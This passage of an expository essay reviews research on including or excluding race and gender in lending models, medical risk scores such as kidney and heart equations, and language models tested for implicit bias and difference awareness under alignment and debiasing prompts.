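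Default rates are misleading too. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and lends to everybody below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of about 3 percent, and most in another about 8 percent, the second group will default far more often. An observer might conclude that the lender was lenient with the second group, even though it applied the same rule to both. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The risk of borrowers at the threshold shows the lender's standard, but a group's average risk is a poor guide to it.

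The same objection applies to Kelley and colleagues' measure, the percentage of approved applicants who repay, because it is 100 minus their default rate. Some gap between women and men could remain even if the lender were perfectly accurate. Comparing the gap across legal regimes is safer, since the pool of applicants stays the same, but the factor of 2.8 does not measure how much women lose.

Coots and colleagues instead used the economist Gary Becker's test, which compares profits across groups. A lender that prices accurately charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover their higher losses, so it should earn about the same return on every group, even when default rates differ. A higher return on one group suggests that its members paid too much for their risk.

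The researchers measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount lent. A lender that lends $1,000 and receives $1,083 a year later has earned 8.3 percent. The researchers added up each group's payments month by month and calculated one rate per group. Defaults lower the return because the expected payments never arrive.

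| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |

Women paid almost the same interest as men although they defaulted less often, so the platform overcharged them relative to their risk and earned more from them. Black borrowers got a favourable rate for their risk, because they paid about the same as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often, and the platform earned less from them.

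The amounts are modest for any one borrower. The average loan to a woman was about $9,400. An interest rate 0.8 percentage points lower would save her roughly $140 on a three-year loan of that size, repaid on schedule.

### Other explanations for the gap

A gap in profit doesn't prove mispricing by itself, because a lender may aim for different returns on different loans. This platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, which could explain the results only if men and Black borrowers had been safer customers. They were among the riskiest, and the platform's targets for them were among the highest, so accurate pricing should have made their loans slightly more profitable than average.

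Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, accepting only offers that were cheap for their risk. The researchers tested this with a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. Loans to men and to Black borrowers would still have been less profitable. The estimate involves some extrapolation, because repayment data exist only for people who took a loan, but it provides no evidence that shopping around caused the gap.

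The more likely cause is the blind risk model. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables, again without race or gender. It predicted defaults accurately for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates followed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

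The audit doesn't establish why the permitted variables miss these differences. One possibility Coots and colleagues mention is that borrowers with similar finances differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month.

Other lending data show a similar pattern. Coots and colleagues cite research in which consumer credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study that found scores were 6 to 8 points too low for creditworthy women. The audit covers one platform and tests only prices, so a lender could pass even if it refused loans to minority applicants at random, as long as it priced the remaining loans fairly. The platform also had to infer race, so the true racial gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

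### What adding race and gender changed

The researchers then trained an aware model, which used the inferred race and gender. Its predicted default rates matched the observed rates for every group, unlike the blind model's.

The blind and aware models predicted default about equally well overall. The area under the curve is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. It was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware model, a difference well within the margin of error. Höltgen and Oliver's observation that blindness reduces accuracy only slightly holds here too. But including race and gender changed who got a loan and at what price, which a lender that looked only at this figure would have missed.

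| Borrowers | Change in approval rate with the aware model | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | About the same |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 point | About the same |

These are predictions, since no lender used the aware model. They suggest that women would gain mainly through more approvals, because their average interest rate would barely change. Women who already qualified might still pay less. The newly approved women would probably be riskier and pay higher rates, which could keep the average from falling.

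Blindness slightly harmed women on this platform. It gave Black borrowers more loans and lower prices than an accurate model would, which is roughly what its supporters would hope. How much these borrowers benefited is harder to judge, because some of the additional borrowers will have used the money well and repaid it, while others will have defaulted and might have been better off without the loan. The profit test counts a cheap loan as an advantage to the borrower in either case.

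Using both race and gender would correct the error for women but take that advantage away from Black borrowers. A lender could add gender and leave out race, which Coots and colleagues did not test, but it would then have to explain why it corrected the pricing error for gender but not for race. Within each racial group, loans to women earned more than loans to men, so a Black woman probably pays more because the model omits gender and less because it omits race.

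The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 were written when loan officers decided case by case, and forbidding them to consider race or sex was a natural way to restrain prejudice. When the same ban applies to a risk model, it leaves the model's errors about each group in place. As Coots and colleagues read the case law, charging women more than their risk warrants could be illegal as disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without a justification in creditworthiness. Using gender to correct the price would be disparate treatment, which the law also forbids. A lender might avoid this conflict by finding new, permitted variables that account for the differences the model misses, but the researchers don't know what those would be or whether anyone could collect them.

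## Medical risk scores without race

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly takes an injection and several timed urine samples, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. From 1999, the standard American equation also included race. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) reports that this equation raised the estimate by 21 percent for patients recorded as Black, and that a successor published in 2009 raised it by 16 percent. The reasoning was that Black people have more muscle on average, and so more creatinine in their blood than other people whose kidneys work equally well.

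A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. Patients in the United States can qualify for a transplant evaluation once their rate falls below 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Under the 2009 equation, a blood test that gave a white patient a rate of 19 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex a rate of 22, so the Black patient had to wait to qualify.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) tested the race term on 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Direct measurements were available for 311 of them, all with poor kidney function. In this group, the equation overestimated kidney function by an average of 3.1 points with the race term and underestimated it by 1.7 without the term. Among patients near the transplant cutoff, with a measured filtration rate of 20 to 25,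 the estimate was 5.1 points too high with the term and 1.3 too high without it. Dropping the term would have brought the median patient below the cutoff 1.9 years sooner.

Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker uses extra information correctly, and applying a single multiplier to every Black patient did not meet that condition. Among patients with a measured rate of 40 to 45, the average estimate was almost exactly right with the race term and 5.9 points too low without it. Some of this contrast would appear with any noisy estimate, because such estimates tend to be too high for people with the lowest measured values and too low for those with the highest. But the transplant rules used the equation at the low end, where the race term did the most harm.

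The equation that replaced it in 2021 has no race term, and its developers fitted it to Black and non-Black patients together. Like any pooled score, it errs in opposite directions for the two groups. Cusick and colleagues cite validation work in which the new equation underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in everyone else. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues for the old equation, objects that an estimate of 75 now means quite different kidney function in the two groups, whereas under the 2009 equation it meant essentially the same for both.

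For Black patients, the new error makes the kidneys look sicker than they are. That helps patients who need a place on a transplant list, but it may hurt those whose doctors cut the dose of a useful drug because the kidneys seem too weak to clear it.

### What followed the removal

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas for listing patients in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Waiting time counts towards a patient's priority, but the ban did not restore the years that some patients had already lost. A second rule, which took effect in January 2023, required hospitals to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race-based formulas and credit them with the lost time.

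HealthDay (2026) summarises a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, hospitals had corrected 21,119 waiting times, adding a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate then declined slowly, in parallel with the rate for other candidates, for whom the policy produced no significant change. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 people with corrected times received a kidney during the study. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got a correction, perhaps because some hospitals lacked the resources to retrieve old laboratory results.

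These are measured benefits to Black patients, but most of the evidence concerns the correction. Hospitals had to know which candidates were Black to make the correction, so it depended on the attribute that the new equation leaves out. A monitoring report by OPTN (2024) found that Black patients' chance of a transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points after the ban. Hospitals were also making the corrections during that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the ban.

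Cusick and colleagues looked for an effect earlier in the disease, when doctors decide whether to refer patients to a kidney specialist. They used the records of 547,194 adults at Stanford Health Care, which adopted the race-free equation in December 2021. Compared with the 2009 equation, the new one lowered Black patients' estimates by an average of 10 percent and moved 18 percent of their measurements into a more severe stage of disease. The researchers then compared referrals with those expected from the earlier trend.

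| Black patients, per 10,000 each quarter | With the race-free equation | Projected with the old equation |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 34 | 38 |
| Visits to a kidney specialist | 188 | 189 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Most of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, and doctors also consider other factors, such as protein in the urine or diabetes, when deciding on referrals. The median wait for a clinic appointment also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, but adjusting for this did not change the result. Only 5 percent of the patients were Black, and the data are compatible with anything from a 43 percent fall in their referrals to a 23 percent rise.

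The Stanford result is compatible with the transplant figures. A transplant list uses a strict numerical cutoff, so a shift in the estimate changes who qualifies, while a referral depends on a doctor's judgment of the whole patient.

A better measurement might make the argument over race unnecessary, like the strength test in Schurz's factory. Blood levels of the protein cystatin C depend less on muscle than creatinine levels do. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that, in patients in England, the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, but found no evidence of such a gap in equations that included cystatin C. However, among Zelnick and colleagues' patients, an equation based on cystatin C alone overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points, a larger average error than the race term had caused.

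### A family history that predicts cancer in only one group

Leaving race out of a colorectal cancer risk score made Black patients look healthier than they were, as including it had done in the kidney equation. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them recruited at community health centres in the American South. About 69 percent were Black and the rest white. None had a history of colorectal cancer when they joined, and the researchers used surveys, cancer registries and death records to see who developed it within ten years.

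Risk scores give weight to a known warning sign, having a parent or sibling with cancer. But a medical record includes this history only if the patient knows it and a clinician asks. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9 percent versus 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't know, although cancer was more common among them.

Zink and colleagues first checked how well a reported family history predicted cancer in each group. They express this as an odds ratio, where 1.74 means that people with a family history had 74 percent higher odds of cancer than similar people without one, and 1 means no difference. They then built a blind score from standard risk factors such as age, smoking and past screening, and an aware score that added race and let the weight on family history differ by race.

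| Odds ratio for a reported family history | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Each group separately, allowing for age | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Blind score | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Aware score | 1.80 | 1.02 |

The blind score is a compromise between the two groups that fits neither well, like the pooled model of arrest records in the uneven policing example. It also counts a blank family history as the same evidence of low risk for everyone. In the aware score, Black participants with no reported history had 38 percent higher odds of cancer than white participants with none. The blind score therefore underpredicted Black participants' risk and overpredicted white participants'.

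If a clinic had offered screening to the half of participants with the highest risk scores, Black participants would have made up 66.1 percent of those selected using the race-blind score and 74.4 percent using the race-aware one. They made up 69.1 percent of the sample and, judging by the cancer rates in each group, roughly 72 percent of those who developed cancer.

Overall accuracy barely changed, with the area under the curve rising from 0.606 to 0.613 for all participants and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. Both scores are weak, since random guessing would give 0.5. As in the lending audit, the overall figure did not show the change in who would be selected.

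Poor records explain less of this than Zink and colleagues suggest. Suppose that one in ten Black participants with no reported history actually had an affected relative, and that this raised their odds by 80 percent. The average odds for everyone in that group would rise by 8 percent, far short of 38 percent. The odds ratio for family history would fall from 1.80 to about 1.67, still well above 0.98. Zink and colleagues accept that other causes, including access to care and the environment, contribute to the higher risk, and they found the same pattern after adjusting for income, education and insurance. The race-aware score was better calibrated whatever the reason, but much of its advantage probably comes from race acting as a proxy for unrecorded causes.

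The study also covers only the scores, not their effect on who gets screened. American guidelines recommend colorectal screening by age, starting at 45, so it's unclear how many Black patients would miss a test because a clinic used the race-blind score.

### Cancer that returns

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors must decide how closely to monitor patients for recurrence. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 4,230 patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California to predict recurrence within three years. The researchers flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5 percent for close monitoring. They set the threshold low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

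Their aware model included race and ethnicity and let the effect vary by cancer stage. Each cell in the table gives the blind model's figure first, then the aware model's. Net benefit is the number of recurrences caught minus a penalty for false alarms, expressed as a percentage of the best possible score.

| Patients | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
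|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 |

The model without race missed recurrences in Hispanic patients almost four times as often as in white patients. Adding race narrowed the gap, partly because the model then missed more recurrences in white patients. Based on group sizes, the model with race caught about ten more recurrences among minority patients and missed about ten more among white patients. The overall share missed stayed at about 7 percent.

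Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The net-benefit figures are less favourable, especially for Black patients, for whom the model without race did slightly better. Among these patients, the model with race caught about one more recurrence but raised nearly 50 more false alarms. A threshold of 5 percent implies that catching one recurrence is worth 19 false alarms, so the additional false alarms outweighed the benefit. All of these differences rest on a handful of patients, and several could be due to chance.

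Small samples also explain why more elaborate models did no better. Khor and colleagues fitted a separate model to each racial group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend when the recorded outcome is accurate. With only 490 to 937 patients in each minority group, these models ranked patients less accurately than the race-blind model. Monitoring every Hispanic patient would have yielded a higher net benefit (67.5) than using any of the study's four models.

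*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* found a similar tradeoff between groups. When the model included race and ethnicity, it identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would.

### What a more accurate score is worth to patients

Large errors in a race-blind risk score can do little damage to patients' health. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) show why in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, using three risk scores that American doctors use with race as an input. They made a blind version of each score by taking the weighted average of the predictions made with race.

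They count the benefit of treating a person who has the disease, or would otherwise develop it, as 1 unit. They subtract *c* units for the money, time and side effects of treating anyone, sick or healthy. Treating a person with risk *r* therefore gains *r* − *c* on average, which is positive when *r* exceeds *c*. A treatment threshold of 7.5 percent for statins, which lower cholesterol, thus sets *c* at 0.075.

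Suppose a blind score wrongly puts 100 people with a true risk of 8.5 percent just below the 7.5 percent threshold. Treating them would have brought 8.5 units of benefit and 7.5 units of burden, so the mistake loses a net 1 unit across all 100 people. The loss is small because treating and not treating were almost equally good, as with the court's decision about a woman just under its threshold. A person with a risk of 30 percent would lose far more by going untreated, but a blind score would have to be very wrong to put that person below 7.5 percent.

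| Decision | Threshold | Patients who get the same decision from both scores | Blind score's benefit over treating nobody, per 10,000 people | Further gain from the aware score, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

For heart disease, using the race-aware score adds 2.0 units of benefit per 10,000 patients, where one unit is the benefit of treating one more person who needs it, with no downside. About 2 percent of patients get a different decision, and they gain about a hundredth of a unit each on average. The gains were largest for the groups whose race-blind scores were least accurate, such as Black patients for heart disease and Hispanic patients for lung cancer, but no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000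 for any disease. The heart disease gain hardly matters to a single patient, but it may matter to a health ministry because it adds up to 10,000 units across a population of 50 million.

The argument depends on doctors being free to treat everyone who would benefit. When treatment is scarce, the threshold depends on supply and may be far above the point of indifference. Coots and colleagues imagine that only people with a heart risk above 12 percent, about a quarter of the population, can have statins. Someone wrongly placed just below that threshold loses a treatment that was clearly worth having. Here, the race-aware score gains Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 beyond the 533 they get from the race-blind score. Some of that comes from other groups, who get lower priority, so the overall gain is smaller.

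Donated kidneys are scarce in this way. An error of a few points in the old equation could add years to a Black patient's wait for a kidney, whereas errors of similar size in a statin score usually do almost no harm.

All of these figures depend on the aware scores being correct, which is doubtful for heart disease because the equations in the study tend to overestimate risk. They also depend on treatment benefiting every patient equally. If one group gains more from early treatment, withholding race from the score could harm that group more than the table indicates. And if the recorded diagnoses are biased, adding race could make the scores worse.

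### The switch to PREVENT

Those heart equations, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had been the American standard since 2013. In March 2026, the country's two main heart associations replaced them in their cholesterol guideline with PREVENT, a set of equations that doesn't use race. PREVENT adds kidney function and has optional inputs for blood sugar and for the social deprivation of the patient's zip code. Its risk estimates are also lower, so the guideline lowers the threshold for considering treatment to a ten-year risk of 3 percent. *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (epocrates, 2026) describes this as roughly equivalent to the former 7.5 percent.

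Supporters of race-free scores argue that race is a poor stand-in for the causes of disease. The kidney equation assumed extra muscle in every Black patient, including those made frail by illness. Broad categories can also hide large differences. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients in Northern California. PREVENT overestimated the risk of heart attack and stroke for Asian patients as a group, but its estimates were accurate for patients of Indian origin and much too high for those of Filipino and Chinese origin. A single correction for "Asian" would have made the estimates wrong for the Indian patients.

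Another argument for leaving race out is the effect that asking about it has on patients and doctors. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen describes having to ask or guess a patient's race at the end of a visit because the calculator required it. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that including race in a score may encourage the belief that racial groups differ by nature, and may stigmatise people who are already badly treated. By their estimate, the health benefit of including race is a few units per 10,000, so a modest gain in trust from removing it could outweigh that benefit, although nobody has measured trust on the same scale.

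Nolen also writes that the science became more accurate once race was removed. Yan and colleagues did find that PREVENT predicts better than the old equations, both overall and within racial groups. But this doesn't show that removing race helped, because PREVENT's developers also had far more recent data, from millions of patients, and added new inputs.

The social measures were meant to capture what race had stood in for, but they only partly do. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied the old and new equations to 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville, including the deprivation index for almost all of them. Among patients not already taking statins, moving from the old equations with a 7.5 percent threshold to PREVENT with a 3 percent threshold would make 27.5 percent more people eligible. The number eligible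 would rise by 32.7 percent among white patients but fall by 4.7 percent among Black patients. Including the index narrowed this gap somewhat by lowering the scores of patients who weren't Black.

Wright and colleagues write that removing race could "paradoxically reduce prevention in the very populations it aims to protect". Their comparison can't show whether removing race has this effect, because the equations differ in much more than race. Some of the Black patients who lost eligibility may have qualified only because the old equations overestimated their risk.

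Yan and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, though. Their calibration slope is 1 when predictions match events and higher when the equations underestimate risk. For heart attack and stroke, it was 1.21 for Black patients and 1.08 for white patients. If the slope for Black patients also holds at low scores, a Black patient whom PREVENT puts at 2.5 percent has a true risk of about 3 percent, but their score falls just short of the point at which a doctor would consider a statin.

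By Coots and colleagues' reasoning, each patient in that position loses little, and the guideline is too new for anyone to have counted the heart attacks that followed. Wright and colleagues point out that Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely than white patients to be taking them. That gap predates PREVENT, and no equation will close it by itself.

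## Language models trained or told to ignore group differences

The designer of a risk score can withhold race or gender by deleting a column from its data. A chatbot takes in free text, where signs of a person's race or gender may appear anywhere, so developers usually leave them in and try to stop the model from acting on them. One method is alignment, further training that teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Another is a debiasing prompt, an instruction such as "ignore race and gender" added to the user's question. In both cases the information still reaches the model, so it is harder to say what the developer has withheld. Researchers have studied this problem by comparing aligned models with base models (the same models before alignment), and models told to ignore a fact with models that never received it.

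### A word test before and after alignment

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3, Meta's family of models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 9,232 prompts adapted from psychological tests of stereotyping. In the implicit prompts, they gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour once. In the matching explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that black is more related to one of the words and white to the other. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or terms for innocence and guilt.

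A model that rejects every stereotype would score 0 percent on the explicit prompts. On the implicit prompts, an answer is biased if it pairs "black" with the negative word, so a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Share of biased answers | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
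| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the stereotype where the prompt stated it openly, but strengthened it where the prompt only hinted at it.

Two variations suggest that this happened because the aligned model was treating the bare words "black" and "white" as colours. When the researchers replaced them with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5 percent of the time. When they told it to consider black and white "purely as colors", it gave the negative word to "black" 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without that instruction.

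### What the activations showed

Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model gives "black" and "white" a racial meaning in a word-association prompt. Activation patching copies a word's activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The researchers first asked the model whether "something", a placeholder, refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they ran the word-association prompt, saved the activations for "black" and "white", and put them in the placeholder's position in the question. If those activations carry a racial meaning, "race" should become a more probable answer.

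Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers they took activations from. The aligned model scored 0.188 for the bare words, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours, and −0.345 for names. The base model's scores were all close to zero, so its activations fitted either meaning about equally well.

Sun and colleagues infer that the caution alignment instills works only when the activations represent race. To test this, they saved the activations for "black" and "white" from a text that was plainly about race and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Inserting them in the early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 of the model's 32 had little or no effect. Concept erasure, by contrast, would try to remove the racial concept.

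They also fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to people, which cut biased answers to 42.4 percent. This larger effect is harder to interpret because the sample answers also described discrimination, for instance at work, so the model may have learned to produce statements about unfairness as well as a different meaning for the two words. Some versions also failed to answer more often. After fine-tuning on all layers, 16.8 percent of responses to a further set of questions about bias gave no explicit answer, up from 0.7 percent before.

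The patching and both interventions used a smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion weights. Even after alignment, this model gave biased answers to 61.1 percent of explicit prompts, so its answers to those prompts had much less room to get worse than the larger model's. For the larger model, the researchers used a method that turns activations into sentences. On implicit prompts, this method produced 74 percent fewer sentences about race for the aligned version than for the base version. The number also fell by 60 percent on explicit prompts, where alignment had almost removed the bias. Losing some racial content therefore doesn't always make the answers more biased, though the aligned version still had about twice as many sentences about race for explicit prompts as for implicit ones.

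### Whether a colour word measures harm to people

If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, its answers link a colour with grenades and guilt, as English does in expressions such as "black mark" and "blacklist". The prompts describe no people and don't indicate that the words are racial. One could argue that alignment made the model better at resolving an ambiguity, and that the score rose because the measure counts the colour reading as prejudice.

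Sun and colleagues anticipate this. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. That is a reasonable standard for text people read, since a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't inspect the model's activations. But it measures possible offence or the reinforcement of a stereotype, not whether a model would treat a Black defendant or job applicant worse. The prompts with names come closest to testing that, and they showed a tilt against white names.

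So the study identifies a plausible weakness but doesn't establish a backfire. If a model is cautious only when its activations represent race, it may not be cautious with a text that concerns race but doesn't make this clear. A direct test would put the ambiguous word in a case file or a reference letter and ask the model for a decision about the person.

### Questions on which groups differ

Alignment could also harm people by making a model deny differences that matter to them. Suppose a clothing store bans headwear. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the store may apply its ban to a job applicant who wears a baseball cap but not to one who wears a hijab. A chatbot that treats the two alike misinforms a Muslim applicant about her rights.

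Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built eight benchmarks around such cases, with a total of 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Four descriptive benchmarks cover facts: the religions of different countries, who works in which occupation, discrimination law, and which religious groups could argue for asylum. Four normative benchmarks cover questions that depend on values, such as which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful. The correct answer names one group in half of each benchmark's questions, and in the rest it is that the groups are equal or deserve the same treatment.

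| | Names group 1 | Names group 2 | Answers "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is correct | A | B | C |
| "The same" is correct | D | E | F |

Each letter is a number of answers. Difference awareness, or DiffAware, is the share of correct answers among the questions where a difference exists:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness, or CtxtAware, is lower if the model also names a group where it shouldn't:

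CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

Random guessing scores one third on both, and a perfect model scores 1. The three invented models below each answer 100 questions of each kind.

| Invented model | A | B | C | D + E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 60 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Usually answers "the same" | 30 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
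| Usually names a group | 85 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

A model can do well on either measure by being careless about the other.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Of the 37 older benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 reward identical treatment. Models that did better on a general test of knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, so greater capability alone did not correct the problem.

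The researchers then added four published debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most on the normative benchmarks but also on questions of fact. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither women nor men were. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because a model told to avoid bias is more likely to grant a claim to one group than to deny it to both.

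Some of this fall was almost inevitable, because one of the prompts tells the model to answer as if someone had removed every protected characteristic from the question. Without the groups, a question about which of two religious groups faces persecution has no answer, so a model that answers "neither" is following instructions. The milder prompts are better evidence because they ask only for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes, and a correct employment statistic meets that request.

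Wang and colleagues also tried three prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences. These raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups they should have treated alike. A general instruction in either direction changes how often a model names a group, but does not make it much more accurate about when to name one.

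The normative scores depend on the values built into the questions. One benchmark is based on the view that employers should make extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups into well-paid jobs, and a person who opposes affirmative action would reverse many of its answers. The factual errors are harder to dispute. The study doesn't measure what happened to anyone who relied on the wrong answers, but someone misinformed about a right to wear a hijab is among the people the fairness instruction was supposed to protect.

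### A shortcut to equal treatment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models already have difference awareness. Questions about group differences require a model to judge both whether a difference matters and what follows from it. Zhang and colleagues propose that models faced with both judgments at once fall back on the simpler rule of treating everybody the same. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

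Their remedy separates the judgments into two prompts. The first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, equal liberty and the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and asks the model which one applies to the question. The second asks for the answer. The researchers tested this on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, some released in 2026. It produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, ahead of asking directly, stating the principles without separating the steps, using debiasing prompts, and showing the model two solved examples.

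The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, show both the gain and its cost. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of question equally.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, asked directly | DiffAware, debiasing prompts | DiffAware, two stages | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1% | 12.0% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
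| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 24.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 11.6% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

The debiasing column averages three variants, one of which just repeats the question. A much newer model clearly still shows the drop that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 models.

The two-stage method raised DiffAware on all four benchmarks but lowered accuracy on two. Luna first answered that a difference mattered in 96.7 percent of the affirmative action questions, although it mattered in only half. Nine of the ten models gave similarly lopsided first answers, with an average split more extreme than 80 to 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method moved the shortcut to the first stage rather than removing it.

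When they also replaced the model's first answer with the correct one, Luna's DiffAware reached 91.6 percent on affirmative action, but only 49.2 percent on harmful assumptions and 43.9 percent on harmful phrases. A correct answer also has to name the right group, so on affirmative action Luna evidently already had the information about which groups were underrepresented and lacked only the cue that it was relevant. The claim that the model already has this awareness is therefore well supported on affirmative action, but much less so on the other two benchmarks.

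Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven of the smaller models. They compared activations after a "liberty" label with activations after a "difference" label to find the individual units, or neurons, that responded most to each. With no label, the liberty, or equal-treatment, neurons were more active than the difference neurons in over 70 percent of questions in six of the seven models. Switching off the equal-treatment neurons made correct equal-treatment answers about 35 percent less common, while switching off random neurons had little effect. This fits the idea of a default rule, though neurons chosen by their response to a label may partly encode the label itself.

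### Telling a model to forget what it has read

The usual view is that race and gender should make no difference to many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan application. A debiasing prompt for these decisions should therefore be judged by whether the model gives the same answer it would have given without that information. Researchers can check this by deleting the information and running the model again, which they can't do with a person.

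In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters, in which "yes" always favoured the applicant. They wrote eight versions of each decision, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". On this scale, a gap of 1.34 multiplies the odds by almost four.

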